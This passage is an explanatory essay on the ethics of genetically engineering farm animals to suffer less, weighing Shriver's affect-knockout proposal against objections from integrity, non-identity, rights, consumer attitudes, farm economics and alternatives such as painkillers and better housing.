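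The objection that the animals would be unnatural is weaker. Shriver and McConnachie point out that if "natural" means free from human interference, then antibiotics and selective breeding are unnatural too. Bovenkerk (2020), in *Ethical perspectives on modifying animals*, is more sympathetic to such objections, but says that many of them concern how people experience genetic modification and how it affects their view of the world. Objections of that kind may be good ones, but they do not show that creating the animals would wrong them.

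### Telos

Webster thinks we should respect an animal's telos, which he explains as "the pigness of a pig". He takes the term from Rollin, who used it for the needs and interests that make up an animal's way of life. Rollin did not think telos ruled out engineering. In a passage that Sandøe and colleagues quote, he wrote that telos is not sacred and that "what is sacred are the interests that follow from it". His example was a hen engineered to have no urge to nest. In a battery cage, this hen would suffer less than an ordinary hen, which needs a nest and cannot have one. Rollin did not think this would wrong the hen, though he thought changing the cage would be far better.

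Rollin's hen no longer has the need that its cage frustrates. A sow engineered as Shriver proposes would not mind pain, but it would still need to turn round, root in the ground and be with other pigs, and a crate prevents all of that. On Rollin's view, it is therefore permissible to create the sow but wrong to keep it in a crate.

On another view, which philosophers call perfectionism, an animal loses something when it cannot live as its kind does, even if it never feels the loss. Sandøe and colleagues illustrate this with a neutered cat, which has lost something it once had. A hen that has always been blind has not lost its sight in that sense, so the perfectionist has to explain why the way its ancestors lived should set the standard for its own life.

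### Integrity and dignity

Bernice Bovenkerk and two colleagues argued in 2001 that modification can damage an animal's integrity (its wholeness or intactness). De Vries notes in *Genetic engineering and the integrity of animals* (2006) that the idea did not originate in debates about genetic engineering, and that people later extended it from the individual animal to the genome and the species. A species cannot suffer, and damaging a species does not obviously wrong any animal.

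Gavrell Ortiz (2004), in *Beyond Welfare*, rejects the integrity objection but defends a related one based on dignity. On this view, respect for an animal's dignity gives us a reason to let it develop the functions normal for its species, even if its welfare would be better without them. Other considerations can override this reason.

Shriver and McConnachie answer both objections with a choice between creating an animal that has an engineered deficit but a life with more good than bad, and creating an unmodified animal whose life has more bad than good. They argue that anyone who gives integrity or dignity some weight against welfare must sometimes choose the unmodified one, a conclusion they find unacceptable.

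The argument works if integrity adds to the value of a life. Suppose the modified animal's welfare is +1, the unmodified animal's is −1, and the unmodified animal's integrity is worth 3. The unmodified animal's life then has a total value of 2 and the modified animal's has a value of 1, so we ought to create the unmodified animal even though its life is miserable. If integrity is worth less, the same conclusion follows only when the two animals' welfare levels are closer together.

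A pluralist, who thinks that both welfare and integrity matter, does not have to add them up in this way. Shriver and McConnachie mention one alternative, suggested by a reviewer, in which integrity is a tiebreaker that counts only when welfare is equal. They reply that Bovenkerk's group and Gavrell Ortiz give integrity more weight than that, and that a tiebreaker would be no objection to a change that improves welfare. They do not consider a threshold view, on which integrity may outweigh welfare when both animals would have lives worth living, but can never justify creating an animal whose life is worse than nothing. This view avoids the result they find unacceptable and still leaves an objection to some engineering.

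However, the threshold makes a great deal depend on whether a life falls just above or just below zero. It also weakens the objection on the worst farms, where Shriver most needs it weakened. If life there is not worth living, and engineering would make it worth living, the pluralist's own rule favours the engineered animals. The objection would then apply mainly to farms where the animals already have decent lives.

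Shriver and McConnachie's second argument uses the philosopher Peter Railton's principle that what is good for someone must be something that person would find at least somewhat attractive if rational and aware. Pigs have no concept of integrity, and a pig that could appreciate it would hardly be a pig. They conclude that an animal's good cannot diverge from its welfare, by which they mean its experience. That conclusion goes further than Railton's principle. A person may care about not being deceived and be worse off for a deception they never discover, so something can matter to an individual without affecting its experience. The principle does count against the claim that integrity is good *for the pig*. Gavrell Ortiz could reply that dignity gives people a reason to hold back, whether or not doing so benefits the pig.

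Schultz-Bergin (2017), in *The Dignity of Diminished Animals*, gives a different reason to doubt the dignity objection. What is normal for a species is usually a good guide to what its members need, but it fails when engineers have changed those needs. Schultz-Bergin still suspects that diminishing animals is wrong, and sketches an explanation based on historical injustice.

### Chicken A and Chicken B

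Both sides have mostly assumed that engineering could make an animal better or worse off. Replying to Thompson, Palmer challenges this assumption with the non-identity problem. An act that determines who will exist seems unable to harm or benefit the individual who results.

Suppose a breeder can produce either Chicken A, which will be blind, or Chicken B, which will see. They would come from different eggs and sperm, so they would be different birds. To harm a chicken, in the ordinary sense, is to make it worse off than it would otherwise have been. Chicken A would otherwise not have existed, so the breeder does not harm it by producing it, even though it will be blind, as long as its life is worth living.

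By the same reasoning, Chicken A is not lucky to be blind, because the worse life of a sighted hen in a violent flock would have been Chicken B's. Thompson wrote that blind chickens are better off than they otherwise might be, and Palmer says this is confused. Shriver makes a similar mistake when he says that, without the sensitisation caused by painful experiences, the animals "would still be better off than they are now". The Oxford Uehiro Centre's blogger does too, in calling pain-free animals a Pareto improvement, a change that makes some better off and nobody worse off. Neither description fits if the engineered animals are not the ones that would have suffered.

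Shriver's argument does not need these claims. His first premise is that we should prevent unnecessary suffering, and a farm whose pigs suffer less contains less suffering even if no particular pig has benefited. Palmer's argument does not refute this premise if it is read impersonally, as a claim about which state of affairs is better. Nor does it refute Rollin's principle of conservation of welfare, which compares engineered animals with their parent stock rather than with how the same animals would otherwise have fared.

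Palmer warns that the impersonal reading may commit people to more than they want. If we should reduce suffering wherever it occurs, we may have to intervene among wild animals. We may also have to breed ever more animals, as long as each adds a little happiness, if we should increase total happiness. Shriver's premise, as he words it, concerns only suffering, so it avoids the second worry. But if reducing suffering is all that counts, having no farm animals at all would be better still, which Shriver would probably accept.

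### Editing an embryo that already exists

Palmer limits the argument to changes made before any particular animal exists. Gene editing does not always fit that description. Shriver and McConnachie note that the modification is generally made in embryos. If a researcher disables a gene in a pig embryo, the resulting animal is probably the same pig that would have grown from the unedited embryo, since one gene seems too small a difference to make it a different animal. Genes alone do not determine identity, since identical twins share nearly all their genes and are still two individuals.

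If the edited pig is the same pig that would have existed without the edit, then the edit can benefit or harm it. This supports Shriver's proposal if the pig has a better life, and counts against it if the pig keeps injuring itself. The objection that engineering closes off an animal's future also becomes relevant again. Palmer had answered that no animal yet exists whose future it could be. For an edited embryo, the answer has to be that the embryo cannot yet feel anything. That is true but less decisive, since the pig it becomes will live with the result.

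The difference affects few animals, because only the founding stock would need editing, and later generations would come from different matings than the pigs farmers would otherwise have raised. Even the founders don't have to begin as ordinary embryos. The hornless cattle that Shriver and McConnachie cite, for example, came from cell lines that researchers had already edited. It would be odd if using one method could wrong a pig and using the other could not, when both produce the same kind of pig. Palmer acknowledges this oddity, and it gives people who are not already consequentialists some reason to take the impersonal reading seriously.

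### The rights objection

The philosopher Tom Regan held that animals with an inner life of their own have a right not to be treated as mere resources, and that raising them for meat violates this right however little they suffer. Shriver did not dispute this in 2009, and replied only that the violation is less bad if the animals do not suffer. Regan could agree and still refuse to recommend raising such animals, just as someone can agree that a painless murder is less bad than a painful one without recommending painless murder.

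Rights theorists will also find it hard to say that engineering the animals adds to the wrong of farming them. As Sandøe and colleagues point out, blinding a sighted hen would violate its rights, but before conception no hen exists to have rights. Confining and killing the engineered hen later does violate its rights, but it would violate a sighted hen's rights in the same way.

In 2018, Shriver and McConnachie tried to find support for the proposal in Regan's theory. His worse-off principle applies when we must override the rights of one group or another. If overriding group A's rights would leave some of its members worse off than anyone in group B would be if we overrode theirs, we should override group B's. Shriver and McConnachie argued that farms will kill both ordinary and engineered animals, but the ordinary ones will suffer more, so if we must farm one or the other, we should farm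 the engineered ones.

This argument faces the same non-identity problem as the objections it is meant to answer. Regan's principle tells us how to choose between individuals who all have rights to override. But if farmers breed engineered pigs, the ordinary pigs they would have bred never exist, so engineering spares them nothing. Shriver and McConnachie cannot use non-identity to deny that engineering wrongs animals and then ignore it when they count the animals they would save. Regan would also deny that we must farm either group, and Shriver and McConnachie accept that we are not really forced to choose between them.

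The rights view supports a stronger objection to the research. Shriver and McConnachie concede that experiments on animals could use them as a means to an end, but say that researchers could in theory avoid this by largely avoiding deliberate harm. That would be difficult here, because researchers would have to put a knockout pig through the avoidance test to find out whether it minds pain. They would also have to test ordinary pigs for comparison, and those pigs would already exist and would mind the pain.

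## Whether the change would reduce suffering on farms

Shriver predicts in premises 5 and 6 that people would eat affect-knockout livestock and that producers could supply them. Suffering could still rise if farmers treated the new animals worse or people ate more of them. Even if suffering fell, another measure might have reduced it more.

### Who would eat the meat

When Shriver published, the closest thing to a test of premise 5 was a survey about laboratory animals, which the Oxford Uehiro Centre's post mentions. Gardner and Alan Goldberg of Johns Hopkins University questioned about 250 people, including scientists and members of the animal welfare community (Gardner 2009, *The Ethics of a “Pain-Free” Animal*). Most respondents, whatever their background, thought that nobody should create a pain-free animal. *Behind the vail of (lots of) ignorance*, a LessWrong post about the results,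 suggests that one reason vegetarians strongly opposed the idea is that they object to using animals as well as to hurting them.

Their opposition does little to weaken premise 5, since vegetarians would not buy the meat anyway. Many respondents, including most of those in animal protection, also said that if a pain-free animal already existed, a scientist would be morally obliged to use it instead of one that felt pain. Someone who thinks this way might object to engineering the first pain-free pig but still prefer meat from its descendants.

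A later survey is more discouraging. Ryan and Weary (2023), in *Public attitudes toward the use of technology to create new types*, asked 747 US and Canadian adults, 675 of them meat-eaters, to rate one of three technologies from 1 (very wrong) to 7 (very right). The average ratings were 2.5 for blind chickens, 2.6 for animals engineered to have no feelings, and 3.7 for cultured meat. Few participants thought the engineering would benefit the animals (8.6 percent for blind chickens and 22.6 percent for insentient animals). People who were more supportive of animal farming rated both kinds of engineered animal lower, which is a problem for a proposal that depends on contented meat-eaters switching to meat from engineered animals.

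Affect-knockout pigs could still enjoy things, so people might prefer them to animals that feel nothing. The survey also did not ask participants to rate present farming on the same scale. Someone who gave blind chickens a 2 might have given ordinary battery hens a 1. And people often buy things they disapprove of, including products from factory farms.

*What do people think about genetic engineering?*, a systematic review of questionnaire surveys, found very low approval of food from genetically modified animals in almost every country surveyed between 1987 and 2006. Shriver and McConnachie reply that such questions do not mention animal welfare and leave people to imagine something grotesque. In their own preliminary survey data, most participants accepted hornless cattle, and people seemed more favourable when told that a modification was meant to improve welfare. This defence works better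 for hornless cattle than for Shriver's original proposal, because Shriver and McConnachie themselves list "painless animals" with headless chickens and chimeras among the extreme-sounding ideas that probably provoke disgust.

### Why a farmer would raise them

In premise 6, Shriver claims that farms could adopt the animals without much burden, but his later work makes this harder to believe. In *Prioritizing the protection of welfare in gene-edited livestock* (2020), he imagines an industry in which most producers protect welfare, but one adopts a modification that harms the animals and makes the farm more efficient. That producer undercuts the others until they copy the modification or go out of business. Shriver expects consumers to react too slowly to prevent this, because years or decades can pass before they learn what happens on farms.

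The same competition would put a farmer who pays extra for pigs that suffer less at a disadvantage. Farmers would buy affect-knockout pigs only if customers paid more for the meat, a law required it, or the pigs saved them money. The last reason is worrying, because an obvious way to save money with an animal that minds pain less is to keep it in conditions that would make an ordinary animal sick with stress or give worse meat.

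Shriver and McConnachie acknowledge that something similar happened with antibiotics, which made some diseases less likely but presumably also let farmers confine animals more closely. They doubt that it would happen again, because companies such as Walmart, Target and Starbucks have committed to better welfare standards and the public would not readily let them abandon these commitments. This reply conflicts with premise 5, that people accept engineered meat because they believe it frees them from responsibility for suffering. People who believe that have less reason to keep pressing for more space and gentler handling.

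### When total suffering would fall

A simple calculation, offered purely as an illustration, shows how much these responses matter. Suppose the knockout removes a share *r* of each animal's suffering. Worse conditions then multiply what remains by *k*, and the number of animals grows by a factor *g*. Total suffering, as a multiple of what it would otherwise have been, is

*g* × *k* × (1 − *r*)

and it falls only if this is below 1. If the knockout removes half of each animal's suffering (*r* = 0.5) and conditions get half as bad again (*k* = 1.5), then 20 percent more animals gives 1.2 × 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.9, a small improvement. With 40 percent more animals the result is 1.05, and there is more suffering than before. The two cancel out when the number grows by a third.

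Nobody has measured these quantities for affect-knockout livestock, but some values are more plausible than others. The factor *g* counts only growth that the change causes, and vegetarians returning to meat could not cause much of it. A January 2026 poll found that about 5 percent of US adults are vegetarian. If all of them started eating as much meat as other adults, *g* would be about 1.05. Growth of 40 percent would require something else, such as much cheaper meat.

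Worse treatment is the more serious danger, especially if the knockout does little. A knockout that dulls persistent pain but leaves fear, hunger and acute pain unchanged might remove only 20 percent of an animal's suffering (*r* = 0.2). A 25 percent worsening of conditions would then cancel the whole benefit, even if the number of animals stayed the same.

### Whether it would keep factory farms going

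Many critics objected more to what the engineering would leave in place than to the engineering itself. The philosopher N. Ann Davis, in a letter about Shriver's New York Times article, called it deeply repellent that people devote so much energy to new ways of exploiting animals (Kazez 2010, *Letters on Shriver*). A reader of Kazez's blog replied that opponents were treating the reduction in suffering as an illusion, when Shriver's proposal assumes it is real.

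Some critics accepted that the change would reduce suffering. Peter Singer said in New Scientist's *Pain-free Animals Could Take Suffering Out of Farming* (2009) that pain-free livestock would remove his objection about suffering but would not make intensive farming acceptable, because cruelty is not its only flaw. Goldberg pointed to the waste, greenhouse gases and antibiotic resistance that large farms produce. Marc Bekoff, who studies animal behaviour, said that pain is only one reason not to harm animals, and that killing them would be wrong even if they felt nothing.

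Shriver could agree with most of this. In the same article he said that if someone could prove that society was about to end factory farming, he "would be happy to jettison" his idea. The objections count against the knockout only if it would make the end of factory farming less likely, or if it is wrong for reasons other than its effects. Murphy and Kabasenche, two philosophers whose argument Ryan and Weary summarise, hold both views. They ask whether disenhancement is for the animals' sake or is a way to avoid changing the rest of the system, and they argue that it reinforces domination. Being able to redesign a pig to fit its crate presumably gives a farmer more power over it than building the crate alone, whether or not the pig suffers less.

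Animal research offers some evidence that making a practice gentler can draw attention away from the question of whether to do it at all. In the United States, experiments on animals need approval from committees known as IACUCs. Mak (2009), in *The Role of Ethics in IACUCs' Oversight of Animal Research*, cites a study by Barbara Orlans in which many committees focused on adjusting anaesthetics and painkillers and did not discuss whether the research justified the pain. Mak worked for a group that campaigns against animal experiments. Mak also cites research from countries that legally require committees to weigh harms against benefits, where much of the discussion was still about how to refine the procedures.

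### Methadone and slavery

Devolder and Eggel give the fullest reply in their defence of disenhancing laboratory animals. European researchers use about 12 million animals a year, and European law requires them to replace animals where possible, use fewer, and refine procedures to reduce suffering. Devolder and Eggel argue that using animals less able to suffer would be a refinement. They compare this to giving methadone to people addicted to drugs. It would be better if nobody were addicted, but while people are, methadone reduces the harm, and a government can provide it while also fighting addiction.

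They also consider what follows if disenhancement does delay the end of animal experiments. Better conditions for slaves might have delayed abolition, they say, yet people were right to improve those conditions when the improvement was significant and there was no clear evidence of a significant delay. This is a good argument for bigger cages and more painkillers but a weaker one for engineering, because the closest equivalent to engineering would be making the next generation of slaves mind slavery less, which few people would consider a reform.

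Devolder and Eggel concede that Shriver's proposal is much more likely to prolong factory farming than their own is to prolong animal experiments, because European law commits governments to phasing out animal experiments eventually and no law does the same for factory farms. They may be too optimistic about research. They claim as an advantage that proposed experiments would pass the legal test of harm against benefit more easily, because there would be less harm to outweigh. If so, committees would approve some experiments that they would now refuse, and the number of animals used could grow.

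Shriver and McConnachie respond in a footnote to the objection that welfare improvements delay deeper change. They call this claim highly speculative and say that getting people to think about welfare might instead lead to more change. They consider it "highly dubious" to block concrete improvements on such grounds. This is a reasonable defense of existing improvements such as cage-free housing, but pigs that do not mind pain don't exist yet, so both the benefit and the delay are speculative in their case.

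### Other ways to reduce the suffering

Shriver and McConnachie accept that moving to plant-based diets or cultured meat would be ethically better than engineering livestock. Either would spare the animals altogether, use less land, and satisfy people who think animals have a right not to be farmed. If either would also prevent more suffering than the knockout, premise 1 supports the knockout only as a supplement or a fallback.

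Diets are changing slowly. Shriver and McConnachie were encouraged that US sales of almond milk grew by 250 percent between 2011 and 2015 while the total milk market shrank by a billion dollars. But Americans ate more meat per person in 2025 than when Shriver wrote.

Singapore allowed the sale of cultured meat in 2020 and the United States did in 2023, but Florida and Alabama banned it in 2024 and other states followed. In *Palliative Farming*, Moen and Devolder (2022) expected it to take decades to become widely available and affordable. In Ryan and Weary's survey, people who did not eat meat rated it 4.8 out of 7, while meat-eaters rated it 3.5. Still, the public views it more favorably than either kind of engineered animal.

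Better housing reduces problems that Shriver's knockout would probably not affect. A sow with room to turn round is less frustrated as well as less sore. Ryan and Weary describe an argument in which Devolder compares engineering pigs to resist a respiratory disease with giving them more space. More space also makes disease less likely to spread, and it reduces the stress of crowding.

Better conditions for farm animals are hard to secure. Moen and Devolder note that legal standards are often minimal and often broken, and that many US states exempt farm animals from their cruelty laws. There was some progress in 2023, when the Supreme Court upheld a California law that bars the sale of pork from the offspring of sows kept in crates too small to turn round in. Returning animals to pasture would be harder. Shriver and McConnachie doubt that grazing could meet the world's growing demand for meat,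 and Moen and Devolder cite a UN report which found that industrial farms emit less greenhouse gas per unit of protein.

Moen and Devolder also propose giving the animals painkillers. Doctors hesitate to prescribe opioids for long periods because patients become dependent, but they hesitate less with dying patients, who will not live long enough to go through withdrawal. A broiler chicken on a factory farm lives less than six weeks, so Moen and Devolder suggest treating it the same way. They put the cost of a standard human dose at 6.5 US cents for morphine and about one cent for ibuprofen. Farmers could mix the drugs into feed, and in one experiment, chickens that could choose between plain and medicated feed learned to eat an amount of painkiller that suited their condition.

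With drugs, unlike a knockout, a farmer can change the dose or stop if the animals do badly. Drugs might also help chickens, in which nobody yet knows what gene to disable. Moen and Devolder worry about residues in meat, pollution, dependence on drug companies and people stealing opioids from farms, and they do not claim to know that the idea is workable. But anyone persuaded by Shriver's first premise has a reason to investigate drugs before engineering, because the drugs already exist.

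The knockout can be combined with these measures, so it only has to add enough benefit to justify the money and attention it would take from them. It also must not make them less likely to succeed.

### What to treat as fixed

Much of this disagreement is about which facts people may take for granted in an ethical argument. Ideal theory is about how people should act if everyone did what they ought to, while non-ideal theory covers what to do when many people won't. Shriver's argument is non-ideal throughout because it starts from the prediction in premise 4.

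Animal Person's *On “Knockout Animals”*, a response to the New York Times article, suggests that this is a false dilemma, because "we" can easily avoid factory farms and anyone can choose to. New Scientist's *Pain-free Animals Would Not Be Guilt-free* similarly argues that ending factory farming would also end the problem of pain-free animals. But readers who stop buying factory-farmed meat can't make everyone else stop, and Shriver is writing about the animals that other people will continue to eat.

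According to Ryan and Weary, Schultz-Bergin thinks the non-ideal question is legitimate but incomplete. He thinks people also need to consider what sort of world they want to create, because otherwise they never examine the assumptions that produced the problem. Some of Ryan and Weary's participants reasoned this way without philosophical prompting. When told that the choice was between engineered animals and present practice, they rejected both. One wrote, "Animals shouldn't have to change; people and their methods should." Others accepted the choice because they did not expect people to stop eating animals soon. When the scenario was cultured meat, only two responses rejected both options, perhaps because people saw cultured meat as a way out of conventional farming.

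Whether to take factory farms as given depends on who is choosing. Moen and Devolder say that running a farm that drugs its animals, or buying meat from one, may be wrong, but it does not follow that persuading an existing factory farm to use the drugs is wrong. The same distinction applies to Shriver's proposal. A geneticist or a charity cannot close the farms, so either can reasonably take them as given, but this is harder to justify for a government. If competition keeps farmers from buying affect-knockout pigs voluntarily, a government would have to require them, and one with enough support to do that could consider requiring more space instead. Shriver's best answer is that engineered pigs might cost farmers much less than space, and so meet less political resistance. That depends on the price of the animals, which Moen and Devolder expect to be high.

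### From pain to horns and disease

By 2018 Shriver was emphasizing more modest changes. He and McConnachie still discussed affect-knockout livestock, but they gave more attention to editing that would protect animals from disease or let farmers stop painful procedures. Hornless cattle, for example, don't need dehorning. Researchers were also looking for ways to avoid castrating piglets, and others had produced chicken embryos with short, blunt beaks, which might make beak trimming unnecessary. Shriver, McConnachie, Hötzel and others then surveyed 598 US citizens about hornless cows for *Public attitudes towards genetically modified polled cattle* (2019).

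These changes avoid many of the difficulties with his first proposal. We can know that a cow born without horns is spared dehorning without having to find out what it feels, and the cow can still learn from pain. Farmers also benefit, since healthy animals are worth more. But the changes address much less suffering than the first proposal was meant to, because they leave crates, crowding and slaughter as they are. In 2020 Shriver described reducing animals' capacity to suffer as "much more speculative", and said it would be seriously difficult to be certain that their welfare had improved.

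Shriver devoted that article to Rollin's principle of conservation of welfare, which he had used in 2009 only as a safeguard. Rollin had written about inserting new genetic material into animals for human use. Because gene editing need not insert anything, Shriver rewrote the principle to cover any genetic alteration, and he extended it to any purpose except research. He also argued that the principle should be law because of the competition between producers he had described.

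Shriver's principle allows a company to make a change that harms animals if it makes another that helps them at least as much. He says that reducing animals' capacity to suffer could be a powerful offset. A company could then engineer a chicken that grows so fast its legs fail but minds the pain less, and still comply with the principle, which is close to what critics of disenhancement feared. The principle also compares engineered animals with their parent stock, so it does nothing for broilers that breeders have already made miserable. Shriver acknowledges that selective breeding has produced such birds and says that breeders should follow a similar principle.

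England has adopted part of this. Under the Genetic Technology (Precision Breeding) Act 2023, a company that wants to market a gene-edited animal must declare that it does not expect the edited trait to harm the health or welfare of the animal or its offspring. But the regulations that brought the Act into effect in 2025 covered only plants.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the first genetically engineered animal for food in 2015, a faster-growing salmon. In 2020 it approved a pig that lacks a sugar to which some people are allergic. Neither change was meant to benefit the animals. In 2025 the FDA approved pigs edited to resist porcine reproductive and respiratory syndrome, a viral disease that kills piglets and makes sows miscarry. Shriver now favours this kind of change, since the pigs and the farmers both gain. The approval also makes the choice between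 disease resistance and more space, which Devolder compares, a practical one. Farmers might use the pigs' better health as a reason to crowd them.

None of these animals has a reduced capacity to suffer from pain. Shriver suggested in 2009 that science might be very close to the kind of modification he proposed, but Moen and Devolder wrote in 2022 that it was not available.
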